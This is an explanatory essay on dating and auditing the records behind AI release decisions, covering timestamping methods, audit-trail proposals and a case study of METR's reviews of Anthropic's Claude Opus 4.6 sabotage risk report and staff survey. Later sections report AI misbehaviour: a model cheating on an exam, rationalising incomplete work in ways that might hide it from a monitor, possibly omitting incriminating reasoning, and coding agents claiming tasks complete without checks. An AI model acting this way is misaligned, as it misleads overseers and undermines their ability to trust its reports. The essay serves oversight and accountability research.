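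The experiments make Greenblatt's mechanism plausible, but they don't show that a different type of document would fix the problem. The same employees might write the risk report with the same launch in mind, and he accepts that there could still be strong pressure to play down concerns. Ideally, he would have outsiders with no financial stake write the report from inside the company, with access to everything an employee can see.

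Feakins and colleagues blame the habit of justifying a model only once it is finished. Their main example is *Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, which concentrates on deployment decisions. Feakins and colleagues argue that this approach leads developers to call a system safe because they couldn't find anything wrong with it at the end, which they say would be insufficient in any other safety-critical industry. They want developers to build the safety argument throughout a system's life.

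They illustrate this with the danger that a model might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons:

1. The developer identifies the training data as a source of the hazard and recognises that it can't remove every dangerous passage.
2. Engineers train the model to refuse harmful requests, knowing that this method is imperfect.
3. They add a further safeguard to reduce the remaining risk.
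4. A named person, the "risk owner", accepts what is left or pays for more work.

Staff would record the hazards in a log and document each step. If they did this properly, a reviewer could follow a concern from the log to a change in the model and then to a test of that change. At each step, a bad finding could also lead to changes while they were still fairly easy to make. Feakins and colleagues support the approach with long experience from other industries and a worked example, but not with a trial at an AI company.

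The two sides are closer than they first appear. In his essay, Greenblatt suggests that developers might include a safety case in the risk report for reviewers to criticise, though he doesn't want it to be the main focus. This is milder than the position Feakins and colleagues attribute to him. They write that he considers safety cases not useful because developers should collect evidence instead, and they see his criticism as echoing their own.

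Haddon-Cave recommended something similar after Nimrod. He wanted to keep the method but rename safety cases "risk cases", so that people would think about managing risk rather than assume safety. Feakins and colleagues are wary of reviving the idea for AI. They report that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases rather than accompany them. In 2017, Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable tools" if people used them properly.

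Their underlying disagreement is about what a company would do with bad news. If managers would act on it, starting earlier gives them more opportunities to do so, and Feakins and colleagues have the better remedy. If Greenblatt is right that the company wouldn't stop anyway, an earlier start might only produce more paperwork. The Nimrod case partly supports both views. The dangerous design had been in place for years by 2001, which is a good reason to start early. But the authors went wrong because they began with the conclusion, and a team can also do that on the first day of development.

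Company records could help settle the matter. If log entries predate design changes and engineers cite them as the reason for those changes, that would be good evidence that the through-life approach was working. Unfavourable findings that reached the approvers and led to a delay or a restriction would count against Greenblatt's pessimism about that company. Both kinds of evidence depend on reliable dates, because a team could fill in a year's worth of hazard entries in the week before a launch.

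## Establishing when a record was made

A hazard log is easy to backfill because whoever writes an entry also types its date. Paper made this harder. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) describes the bound notebooks in which inventors recorded their ideas. The pages were numbered and sewn in, and inventors left none blank, so there was no space to add an entry later. A manager or notary also signed or stamped the notebook from time to time. A digital file can be changed without leaving a mark on the disk, so for each date a reviewer has to ask who could have altered it and who else would have noticed.

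### Six kinds of date

The table ranks six common kinds of date from the easiest to falsify to the hardest. The order is a rule of thumb. For example, a log kept by a department with no interest in the launch may be harder to falsify than a copy held by a friendly consultant.

| Kind of date | Where it comes from | What it takes to falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Typed date | The author writes it in the document | Typing a different one |
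| File metadata | The clock of the computer that saves the file | A wrong clock setting or a short command |
| Git dates | The clock of the programmer's computer | Two settings, though changing an old entry also alters every later one |
| Server log | A shared machine, usually run by other staff | Administrator access, and changes to any backups |
| Outside recipient's copy | The recipient's own mail or file system | The recipient's help, or a break-in |
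| Trusted timestamp | An independent service that signs a fingerprint of the file | The service's help, or theft of its signing key |

People often type a date on a record in good faith, but it may not be the date they wrote the record. It may be the day of the meeting that a memo describes, or the day someone opened the template. A typed date is also the easiest kind to falsify, as companies that backdated stock options showed.

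File metadata are the dates a computer stores with a file, such as when it was created and last saved. The textbook *Applied Cryptography* says that changing a file's date stamp is trivial. The dates can also become wrong by accident. Copying a folder to a new computer can give every file a new creation date, so that a memo appears to have been created after it was last edited.

Many software teams use Git to store successive versions of their files. Each stored version, called a commit, has an author date, when someone made the change, and a committer date, when someone last put the change into its present place in the history. Routine tidying updates only the committer date, so a gap between the two isn't suspicious. The person making the commit can set both dates to anything. But each commit contains a fingerprint of the one before it, so it can't be older than that one. If a commit is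 dated March 3 and the one before it includes a test result from March 9, the March 3 date is wrong. The hosting server's record of when the commit arrived is better evidence than either date.

Server logs are more reliable because the people who write a safety argument don't usually run the servers. But the administrators work for the same company, and many systems delete old logs automatically. Someone outside the company who received the argument has different loyalties and separate backups. They can also describe what arrived and whether anyone read it, which a timestamping service can't do. An e-mail to an outside evaluator may therefore be more useful than a timestamp for judging whether an argument informed a decision, even though the e-mail is somewhat easier to fake.

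### Dating a memo from both sides

A photograph of a hostage holding today's newspaper must have been taken after that newspaper was printed. If tomorrow's newspaper publishes the photograph, it must also have been taken before that issue was printed. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) generalize this in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*. Proving that a document was created after some moment requires it to report an event that nobody could have predicted. Proving that it was created before some moment requires it to cause an event that other people can observe.

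Suppose a safety memo carries the typed date March 3. It cites the result of a test that finished on March 9, and an outside reviewer received it by e-mail on March 12. The author must have completed this version between March 9 and March 12, despite the typed date. If the executive approved the release on March 5, she can't have read this version. If she approved it on March 10, she might have read it, depending on how quickly the author worked. If she approved it on March 14, this version already existed, but an investigator would still need to find out whether anyone had sent it to her.

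The reviewer received the whole file, so all of it existed by March 12. But the test result shows only that the author wrote or changed one passage on or after March 9, and the rest may really date from March 3. The reviewer would need an earlier draft to find out. Updating a memo and forgetting to change the date is not dishonest.

The earlier limit also depends on the result being hard to guess. An author writing on March 3 could have guessed correctly that the model would fail to break in, but she could hardly have guessed that it would solve 61 of 1,000 tasks, or which ones. But if she could see the score on a screen while the test was running, the limit is the day the figure first became visible. The reviewer should ask the testers about this before relying on March 9.

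The same reasoning narrowed the publication of the Gemini 2.5 Pro safety case to the nine-day window, but no comparable public information showed when it was first drafted.

When two records have close dates, a reviewer should convert their times to the same time zone before concluding that one came first. At 6:30 in the evening of March 11 in San Francisco, it is already March 12 in London, so a Californian approval dated March 11 may have come after a British test log dated March 12.

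### Hash chains

The strongest evidence that a file existed by some date uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Changing a single character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash. A company can therefore hand out the hash of a confidential report without revealing its contents. If the company produces the report years later, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches.

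In the simplest version, the company sends the hash to a timestamping service, which adds the date and time, digitally signs the result and sends it back. This works as long as the service is honest, but it could sign a false date for a favoured customer. Haber and Stornetta devised a way to detect such false dates.

Their solution links the certificates in a chain:

1. A customer sends in the hash of a document, which becomes, say, request number 500.
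2. The service issues a signed certificate with the number 500, the time, the customer's identification number and the hash. It also includes the main details of certificate 499 and a hash of that certificate's own links, which tie it to everything earlier.
3. When request 501 arrives, the service tells customer 500 who sent it.
4. If someone later doubts certificate 500, they ask customer 501 for theirs, which should contain the hash from number 500. They can go on to customer 502, or backwards to 499, for as long as they like.

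The service can't postdate a document, because the certificate would have to include details from requests that haven't arrived yet. It can't backdate one either, because other customers already hold the certificates that would have had to include its details. Haber and Stornetta identify one remaining fraud, which is to fabricate a chain of certificates so long that even the most suspicious challenger would give up checking it.

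The scheme places a document only between the requests just before and after it, so it needs a steady flow of requests. It also relies on customers to keep their certificates, although in a second version the service links each request to several others so that losing one certificate does little harm. Haber and Stornetta also propose a scheme without a central service, in which a document's hash determines which other users must sign as witnesses. If one user in ten is willing to lie and ten witnesses must sign, a forger would have to try about ten billion hashes, on average, to find one that selects only liars.

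Bayer and colleagues later reduced the work of checking the chain by combining hashes in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, until a single hash represented the whole batch. The owner of one document among a million needs to keep only 20 other hashes to show that it belonged to the batch. If someone prints the final hash in a newspaper, library copies all over the world establish the date, and a forger would have to alter those copies too.

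### Timestamps from an outside authority

The usual standard for commercial timestamps is simpler. Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, usually known as RFC 3161, define the messages between a customer and a time-stamping authority:

1. The customer's software computes the file's hash and sends it with the name of the hash function. It can add a large random number, used once, to recognise the reply.
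2. The authority checks that the hash has the right length for that function. The standard forbids it to examine the hash in any other way, and it never receives the file.
3. The authority creates a token with the hash, the time, a unique serial number and the policy under which it works. It signs the token with a key that it uses for nothing else.
4. The customer checks the signature, the hash and the random number, and stores the token with the file.
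5. A later reviewer recomputes the hash from the file and checks that it matches the signed one.

The token can also include the accuracy of the clock. If one authority's clock is accurate to two seconds and another's to three, a reviewer can put a token from each in order only if their times are more than five seconds apart. A difference of a few seconds rarely matters for release decisions, but it sometimes matters for automated logs.

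RFC 3161 doesn't require a time-stamping authority to link its tokens in a chain, so readers have to trust the authority's dates. It also allows an organisation to run an authority for its own internal use. A reviewer should find out who signed a token, because a token from the company's own server is closer to a server log than to independent proof.

A valid token from an independent authority proves that this exact file existed by the stated time and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't prove when the author wrote the file, since she may have kept it for a year before stamping it. Haber and Stornetta therefore treat a timestamp, in general, as evidence only that a document "has not been back-dated". The file could also contain false claims or leave out half of the tests. Nor does a token show who read the file, so a stamped safety case may have been archived without any decision-maker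 reading it.

A dishonest company could write two memos in May, one concluding that the model is safe to release and one that it isn't, and have both timestamped. In June it could make its decision for commercial reasons, then publish whichever memo agrees with it, with a valid May timestamp. The timestamping authority never saw the contents, and RFC 3161 tokens don't identify the customer, so the published token wouldn't reveal that the other memo existed. A numbered list of everything the company had timestamped would reveal it if someone outside the company held a copy.

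A timestamp can also become unreliable as the method behind it weakens. RFC 3161 gives the lengths of SHA-1 and MD5 hashes as its examples, and researchers have since found ways to produce two different files with the same hash under either function. Bayer and colleagues foresaw this kind of failure and proposed that the owner timestamp the document and its old certificate together, using a better method, before the old one breaks. The new timestamp then shows that the old certificate dates from a time when nobody could forge it. A developer that keeps release records for ten years may have to do this at least once.

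### Late assembly and late work

In the United States, auditors of listed companies must complete the necessary procedures and obtain their evidence before they release their report on a company's accounts, but they can assemble the final file afterwards. This rule is in AS 1215, a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates these auditors. They had 45 days to assemble the file until 2024, when the PCAOB adopted a limit of 14 days, with a later start for firms that audit 100 or fewer listed companies.

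After that deadline, nobody may remove anything from the file. People may add to it, but each addition must carry the date, the preparer's name and the reason. The file must also let an experienced outsider see who did each piece of work and when they finished it. If evidence for a step is missing, the auditor must use other persuasive evidence to show that someone took it. An oral explanation can clarify a written record but isn't enough on its own.

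AS 1215 thus separates late assembly from late work, and a reviewer of a safety argument can do the same:

| What staff do after the release | Assembly or work |
|---|---|
| Gather existing test logs into one folder | Assembly |
| Correct page references and file names | Assembly |
| Write out reasons that the approval note gives in brief | Assembly, marked as a later addition |
| Run a test that the argument needs | Work |
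| Decide which score counts as a pass | Work |
| Answer an objection with a new analysis | Work |

Under an auditor's timetable, the file for the hypothetical June 10 release would close on June 24. The company could still write up its reasons in August, but it would have to label the document as an August addition and name its author. The written limit of 20%, the test log of June 2 and the approval of June 4 would then have to support the document's claims. If those three records were missing, the executive's recollection wouldn't be enough under the auditors' rule. This rule is stricter than the counterfactual test, which depends only on what is true, but a reviewer can't check the recollection without records.

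The rule needs adapting because an audit report has one release date, while an AI model may have several, and staff keep testing it after launch. The simplest way is to freeze a copy of the file at each approval and keep adding to the working version. Later work is then available for the next decision without seeming to have informed the previous one.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a stricter rule for computer systems. Part 11 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations covers electronic records that drug makers and other regulated companies must keep. It requires secure, computer-generated audit trails that record the date and time whenever someone creates, changes or deletes a record. A change must not hide the earlier entry. If a technician corrects a reading from 61 to 16, both numbers must remain visible, with the time of the correction. An electronic signature must show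 the signer's name, the time and what the signature means, such as authorship, review or approval.

The last requirement would help with AI releases, because a name at the bottom of a safety case might belong to someone who wrote it, checked it or had the power to reject it. The safety case is an approval record only if the signer had that power. In guidance from 2003, however, the FDA said that it would use its discretion in enforcing the audit-trail provisions, while other record-keeping rules continued to apply.

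### Proposals for AI developers

One recent proposal for bringing these methods into AI companies, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025), lists evidence that an auditor could ask for and a test to apply to each item. Auditors would read the unredacted minutes of the board and its risk committee and look for any deployment that went ahead despite a recorded, unresolved safety concern. They would also look for documented occasions when the company's safety framework stopped or materially changed a release. Such occasions are direct evidence for the counterfactual test because they show what the company did when a finding was bad.

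They would also compare the fingerprint of the model the testers evaluated with that of the model the company deployed, because correct dates don't show that the two are the same. A test that finished on June 2 can't justify a launch on June 10 if engineers retrained the model on June 6. Gomez and colleagues present all this as a design, and don't report that any AI company has tried it.

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, went further and wrote software. They say investigators often can't establish which version was live or who approved it, because the information is scattered across e-mails, configuration files and software logs. They would record human decisions in the same log as technical events. An "approval" authorises something, such as a dataset or a release. A "risk waiver" permits a departure from the normal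 controls, limited in duration or scope. An "attestation" states, for instance, that an evaluation is complete. Each entry names the person responsible and gives the reasons, the models covered, any conditions, and links to supporting documents.

A waiver is especially useful here. Suppose a company's rules require a hacking test before launch, and someone waives the test on May 30 because the test environment is broken. If a safety argument in August cites hacking results as a reason for the June launch, the waiver contradicts it. Without the waiver, a reviewer would have to infer from the lack of any test record that no test took place.

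The prototype is a small open-source library that attaches to common training software and automatically records the start of training, the evaluation results and the saved versions. Staff enter approvals, waivers and attestations through a command-line form. Each entry contains a hash of its own contents combined with the previous entry's hash, and a checking program replays the chain and reports the first mismatch. Ojewale and colleagues describe the effort of adding the library as modest but give no measurements, and they did not test it on a real release decision.

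The chain alone protects better against a careless or junior forger than against the company. Because the first entry starts from a fixed word and the method is public, someone with full control of the log could change an old approval and recompute every later hash, and the chain would still pass the check. They could also delete the most recent entries, since the remaining ones would still form a valid chain. As an optional remedy, Ojewale and colleagues mention anchoring the log to an outside timestamping service. If the company sent its latest hash to an outsider every Friday, it couldn't rewrite anything older than the previous Friday without producing a mismatch.

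They also state that such a log shows the order of events, not what caused them. An approval given an hour after a test may not have been influenced by the test.

Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, measured how much reliable logging slows a system. His prototype records automatic decisions to allow or block requests to an AI system, and returns a signed receipt for each decision. With four parallel workers on an Apple M4 Pro, checking a request without recording it took about 0.001 milliseconds. Writing a signed record raised the typical time to 0.14 milliseconds. Waiting until the record was on disk, so that it would survive a crash, raised it to 16 milliseconds and cut capacity from about 27,000 requests a second to about 240.

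A delay of 16 milliseconds is serious for a service that handles millions of requests, but it hardly matters for release approvals, since a company makes only a handful of them in a month. These figures are good evidence against a developer's claim that a tamper-evident log of approvals would be too slow, although staff time and the protection of secrets may be real obstacles. Beshane acknowledges that his system doesn't check timestamps that a caller supplies, and that a dishonest signer can still leave out records before sealing a batch or show different histories to different people.

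*Soei* (Khan and Kumar, 2026) studied 45 sessions in which software agents wrote code for developers. The agents marked 322 to-do items as complete after editing code, and in 186 cases (57.8%) no check appeared between the edit and the claim. The sample is small, the classifier that identified checks made some mistakes, and the study does not concern the release of AI models. But a reviewer can use the same method by finding the last change to the model or its safeguards before each approval, then looking for a test between that change and the signature.

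Khan and Kumar also found that 40 of 3,548 attempted file changes never succeeded. A log that recorded only the attempts would have shown them as done. Release records can mislead in the same way, because "evaluation requested" and "sent for approval" can look like completed steps in a summary. Their log was a fifth the size of the raw transcripts and left out passwords and other secrets, which appeared in 16 of the 45 raw sessions. Developers therefore have a legitimate reason not to keep everything.

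*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) makes the most ambitious proposal, but also the least supported. A regulator would issue a certificate tied to an "evidence bundle", a collection of documents with a single fingerprint (a hash) fixed at the moment of authorisation. A company couldn't later swap in a better report without changing the fingerprint. The proposal is one author's blueprint, and much of it would need new law, but a company could already use the fingerprint by recording the hash of the decision-makers' papers in the minutes.

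### What the law requires developers to keep

Current AI law emphasizes explanations and retained documents more than proof of their dates. In the European Union, Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs once the relevant duties apply. These logs mainly record how a system behaves in use, so they usually won't show why someone approved it.

The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closer. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models by the time they put it on the market. The full report can follow up to 15 business days later if they send an interim one first. The report must justify why the risks are acceptable and describe how the company decided to proceed, including whether anyone outside the company influenced the decision. Signatories also track the key decisions in their risk management and keep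 documentation for at least ten years. Gomez and colleagues explain that the code's eighth commitment also requires a company to assign responsibility for checking that its risk management is adequate, with the results going to the board or an equivalent body.

If a company describes a committee meeting on June 4, the AI Office can check this by asking for the meeting's papers. But the description is a later account, and the 15-day allowance allows the full report to follow the launch. An interim report helps because it records what the company was prepared to say at the time.

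California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The law lets developers redact trade secrets and certain other sensitive information, but they must describe what they removed, as far as they can, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

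The deadline sets the latest possible date for the report, which rules out an argument written weeks after launch. It doesn't show that the report preceded the decision, because staff could finish it the night before a launch that executives had approved months earlier. Neither SB 53 nor the European code requires developers to obtain independent timestamps or save every draft, so a company can comply with both even if a reviewer can't establish what the approver had read.

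### Signs of missing records

A file may be incomplete even if all its dates are correct. The easiest sign to spot is a gap in numbering. If evaluation software numbers its runs automatically and the file contains runs 1 to 30 and 37 to 40, the absence of runs 31 to 36 should be explained. Beshane built this check into his prototype, which will not open a log with a missing number even if every remaining record is intact. The serial numbers on outside timestamps can't be used to find gaps, because the authority issues them to all its customers and only has to make each one unique.

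Gaps in test records often have ordinary explanations. Suppose 5% of test runs normally crash and leave no result. In 40 runs, a reviewer should expect about two gaps. If crashes were independent, the chance that a particular six runs in a row would all crash would be about one in 64 million. But crashes aren't independent, since one broken server can ruin a whole day's runs, so a reviewer who finds six missing in a row has reason to ask for the server's outage record. If there was no outage, and the missing runs fall in the two days before approval, the gap needs a better explanation.

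References to absent documents are often more informative because they give some idea of what is missing. The minutes may mention "attachment 3" when the file has only two, or an e-mail may reply to a message that nobody has supplied. A document system may show that an executive opened version 7 of a safety case when the archive starts at version 9. The reviewer then knows that the executive read something different from the surviving text, but would need a copy of version 7 to see how different.

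A timestamped hash can also be a clue when the matching file is missing. Under Haber and Stornetta's scheme, the owner can't use the timestamp without the file, but a reviewer can still tell that a file existed and that somebody thought it worth stamping. If a company's log holds three stamped hashes from the week before a release and the company can produce only two of the files, the third could be an early draft, an accidental duplicate or an unfavourable report.

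The reviewer should check the file against the logs and the logs against the file. Each result the safety argument cites should have a matching test run. This check catches invented results but not omitted ones. To find omissions, the reviewer should start with the test runs, or with the bill for the computers that ran them, and look for a result in the file for each evaluation. A bill for 900 hours of testing is hard to reconcile with results that account for 300. Outside evaluators may also have kept reports and messages that the company no longer has.

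Records can be missing unintentionally. In an illustrative audit finding by Gomez and colleagues, a company can't find the conversation records it needs for an investigation because its ordinary retention schedule has already deleted them. Khan and Kumar calculated that a tool that read only about the first two megabytes of each transcript would have missed 48.1% of their data. When records have been deleted, a reviewer can compare the date of deletion with the retention schedule in force at the time. It would be more worrying if someone shortened the schedule after a bad result, or if the system deleted the records of one release but kept those of others from the same month.

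Software numbers each test run before anyone knows the outcome, so deleting a run later leaves a gap in the numbering. But if a tester mentions a worry to the executive over lunch, that creates no number, attachment or log entry, and the reviewer will learn about it only by asking the people who were there.

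## What successive drafts and changed conclusions show

Earlier drafts of a safety argument may contain reasons and doubts that the final version leaves out, and sometimes a different conclusion. If a reviewer can date the drafts, she can see when the argument changed and look for the cause.

### Comparing two drafts

It's better to compare the claims in two drafts than to have software mark every changed word, because most of those changes will be to spelling and layout. For each draft, the reviewer writes down the conclusion, how confident the authors are, their reasons, the evidence for each reason, and any caveats or objections. She can then sort the differences by type and check what happened just before each one.

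| Change | Ordinary explanation | When to ask more |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence added | A test finished | Only the favourable results went in |
| Claim weakened | A bad result or a fair objection arrived | The conclusion that rests on it stayed as strong as before |
| Claim strengthened | A good result arrived, or engineers added a safeguard | Nothing new had arrived |
| Caveat or dissent removed | Someone answered the objection | The person who objected still does |
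| Conclusion reversed | An important finding arrived | Only a meeting, a deadline or a complaint came before it |

The event just before a change isn't necessarily its cause, so the reviewer should lastly check whether the new evidence justifies a change of that size and direction. If a draft says that a filter blocks "nearly all" harmful requests and it then blocks 85% in a test, "most" would be a reasonable correction. Changing the wording to "all" would contradict the result. The reviewer should also list the bad results that led to no change, because comparing drafts won't reveal them.

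A public example is the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on February 5, 2026 (Thompson, *The Memo*, 2026). The first edition of the *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) has no list of changes, but later editions include one. On February 17, Anthropic lowered a score on a difficult general-knowledge exam from 53.1% to 53.0% because a better detector had found three more cases of cheating by the model. In March, it lowered two web-search scores for similar reasons. These changes are easy to accept because each has a stated cause and makes the model look slightly worse.

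In the first edition, Anthropic described an earlier promise to write sabotage risk reports for "all future models" more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Five days later, on February 10, it narrowed this to "all future frontier models". According to the list of changes, the new wording matches the original promise in the Opus 4.5 card, and readers can check that card. Without the list, the edit would look as if Anthropic had quietly weakened its promise just after a launch.

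### When the reasons change and the conclusion doesn't

Suppose another invented company writes four drafts of an argument for releasing a model in June, and every draft concludes that the risk is acceptable.

| Draft | Main reason | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| May 4 | The model can't carry out network attacks | On May 9 it succeeds at 30% of the test tasks |
| May 12 | A filter blocks requests for help with attacks | On May 18 testers get past the filter |
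| May 20 | Staff monitor accounts and would catch attackers | On May 25 the monitoring team reports that it checks a tenth of the traffic |
| May 28 | Other companies' models are just as capable | The company launches in June |

The main warning sign in a series of drafts is that the writers keep replacing reasons they have had to give up without becoming less confident in the conclusion. Three such replacements in a row suggest that the conclusion came first.

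There are innocent explanations, though. The conclusion may be true for several independent reasons, and the writers may have started with the easiest to explain. Engineers may also have changed the system between drafts. If they repaired the filter after May 18, the later drafts are about a safer model, even though the concluding sentence is the same. Or the company may start drafting only after early tests have gone well, so nobody writes arguments for models that fail early, and nearly every set of drafts favours release from the beginning.

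The authors' confidence helps to separate these explanations from the bad one. Suppose a conclusion has three independent reasons behind it, each with an 80% chance of being sound and each sufficient on its own. The chance that all three are wrong is 0.8%. It rises to 4% if one fails and to 20% if two fail. The conclusion might still be right, but it is now 25 times as likely to have no sound reason behind it. Two failures also suggest that 80% was too high. Honest authors would probably say they were less sure, add a safeguard, or at least delay until someone had checked the third reason.

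It also helps to find out where the replacement reason came from. If a plan from April already lists account monitoring as one of the model's protections, the authors didn't invent it on May 20 to rescue the argument.

Authors could make this easier by stating in the first draft which findings would change their minds. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covers Anthropic's first sabotage risk report, on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, suggests something similar. It recommends spelling out which evidence is critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence had come out differently.

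The same review contains a change that new evidence explains. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model might learn to leave out incriminating thoughts. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Over the whole process, METR's objections fell from 17 minor and 6 significant to 9 minor and 3 significant. Some of the final objections were new, so Anthropic must have dealt with more than 11 of the earlier ones.

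### METR's two reviews of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report

In 2026 METR published a review of each of two versions of the sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic defines sabotage risk as the risk that a model's autonomous actions will contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It concluded that this risk was very low but not negligible.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 5 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.6 |
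| February 10 | Anthropic publishes the sabotage risk report |
| February 11 | METR receives an unredacted version and begins its official review |
| February 25 | METR sends Anthropic a draft of its review |
| March 3 | Anthropic sends METR a revised report |
| March 4 | METR submits its reviews of both versions for Anthropic's publication check |

METR's review can't have informed the February 5 release because it hadn't started, but the sabotage report may have. On launch day Anthropic wrote that it had "prepared" the report and would publish it shortly, so some version probably existed by then. But Anthropic doesn't list it among the papers behind the choice of safeguards, which were a report on the model's capabilities and a critique of that report by the internal Alignment Stress Testing team. Those papers went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decided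 which level of safeguards the model needed.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the February 11 version. METR's second review, with the same title, covers the March 3 version and lists the issues it removed: two significant ones, six minor ones, and one already resolved in private correspondence.

One of the significant issues was METR's objection that Anthropic had concentrated on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, when dangerous goals could also arise in other stages of training. The other was a request to specify which abilities a model would need for sabotage, preferably as claims that a test could refute. Several of the minor issues were missing steps in the reasoning. For example, Anthropic had asserted without explanation that poisoned training data would struggle to compete with ordinary data.

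These changes followed an obvious event, METR's draft review, which came six days before the revised report. Most of them didn't require a new experiment, because an author can often fill a gap in reasoning with further explanation. The changes were also modest. METR rated 15 claims in each review, and its ratings improved for only one of them, the claim that Anthropic's standard training was unlikely to produce dangerous and coherent misaligned goals. In February, METR "mostly" agreed with this claim but found significant issues in the reasoning behind it. In March, it rated the reasoning sufficient and agreed with the claim. It accepted the overall conclusion both times.

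The number of issues removed doesn't show how Anthropic dealt with them. METR attached many of its objections to a quoted sentence, and an author can answer such an objection by supporting the sentence, qualifying it or deleting it. In February, METR objected to a sentence of Anthropic's, noting that Opus 4.6 often rationalised incomplete work in its reasoning, for instance by calling a result "directionally correct". METR saw this as a possible sign that the model would hide what it was doing from a monitor. The March review no longer includes the objection, but it still lists the behaviour among its examples of clear misalignment.

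METR's own drafts changed too. In February it wrote that the differences in scale and training between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 "are significant enough" to prevent the older model's behaviour from providing strong reassurance. In March it called them "plausibly significant enough", and the draft no longer requested experimental evidence. METR explains that it updated the text of some issues where Anthropic had resolved part of a disagreement, but it doesn't say whether this was one of them.

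When it announced the two reviews, METR (2026) recommended that readers use the February one, because it covered the report as METR first received it. This is good practice, because readers who saw only the later review would know less about which parts of Anthropic's reasoning had needed repair.

### The staff survey

The revision kept one sentence that METR had criticised. In it, Anthropic wrote that "0 of 16" surveyed employees believed Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that helps it carry out long tasks).

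The survey mattered because Anthropic's automated tests could no longer settle whether Opus 4.6 had reached AI R&D-4, the threshold in the company's rules at which a model can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The model's scores were roughly at the level where Anthropic could no longer easily rule this out, so the company relied mainly on qualitative impressions and the survey. The critic thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, was alarmed that Anthropic had gone ahead on that basis, although he thought every other developer's system was worse.

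Five of the 16 employees first gave answers that implied a more capable model. Three thought it likely that Opus 4.6 would meet the description within three months, and two thought it already could. Anthropic then contacted those five by direct message. The later descriptions of the result differ:

| Source | Description of the survey result |
|---|---|
| First answers | 11 unlikely, 3 likely, 2 already possible |
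| Summary in the system card, February 5 | None of the 16 believed it |
| Sabotage report, February 11 and March 3 versions | 0 of 16 believed it |
| METR's sabotage reviews | All five changed their answers after follow-up |
| METR's later review of automated research | Fifteen put the chance below 50% after follow-up, and one never answered directly |

The last row comes from METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). On March 6, METR began this review of part of Anthropic's first periodic risk report. Anthropic told METR that the fifth employee "was clearly answering something different" but had never directly given the negative answer. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) describes this as counting a missing response as a negative one. METR had itself written in both sabotage reviews that all five people changed their answers.

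In the terms of the earlier table, Anthropic removed dissent from a summary. It did so just after private conversations that produced evidence about what the employees had meant, but no new evidence about the model. According to Anthropic, the employees had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. That is plausible, since the threshold is demanding and easy to misread. Anthropic also disclosed the employees' first answers in its own system card, where METR found them.

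METR had suggested in its sabotage reviews that the follow-up might have pressured people to change their answers. After learning more, METR wrote that it had no reason to expect strong pressure in this case, though it had seen only summaries of the conversations. It still criticized the wording, and proposed saying instead that one participant didn't directly answer and the other fifteen put the chance below 50% after follow-up.

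Even friendly follow-up can bias a count if only one side receives it. Suppose that 20 of 100 employees think a model meets a threshold and 80 don't, and that a tenth of each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. The survey then records 26 positive answers, 8 of them mistaken. If the company asks only those 26 people what they meant, the count falls to 18. The two employees who gave a negative answer by mistake are never asked, so the count ends up two below the true figure of 20. Contacting everyone would remove this error, which is small here but always makes the model look less capable.

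The questionnaire had other problems. Its lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had thought the chance was 40%, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them believed it. METR proposed adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people write any percentage. It also objected to the framing, because the survey's title named the safety level at issue and the key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

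A smaller difference was that the survey asked about "modest" improvements in scaffolding, but Anthropic left out the word "modest" in its periodic risk report. This made the employees seem to have ruled out more than they had. Anthropic wrote in the system card that some respondents thought Opus 4.6 would already meet the threshold with sufficiently powerful scaffolding and tools.

METR sent Anthropic two versions of this review on April 27. In the updated one, METR dropped its objections about the missing answer and the missing word before the corrected text existed, because it expected Anthropic to fix both. METR said it would publish a further review if the actual changes affected its opinions, and again told readers to prefer the original.

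It is harder to say whether the survey informed the release. It came before the launch, and Anthropic names it as a main reason for concluding that the model hadn't crossed the threshold. But the five inconvenient answers led to follow-up questions, and the conclusion didn't change. A different conclusion might not have stopped the launch. Crossing the threshold would have required a security standard that Anthropic was already applying and a case explaining how it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals. Anthropic had promised to write a sabotage report meeting the same standard as such a case whether or not the model crossed the threshold, so that it wouldn't have to rely on subjective judgements about crossing it. The sabotage report may therefore have mattered more than the survey, and outsiders first saw it five days after the launch.

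### Agreement based on later evidence

METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusions about Opus 4.6, but partly because of evidence that didn't exist on February 5. In its sabotage reviews, METR wrote that it was more confident because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new demonstration of ability.

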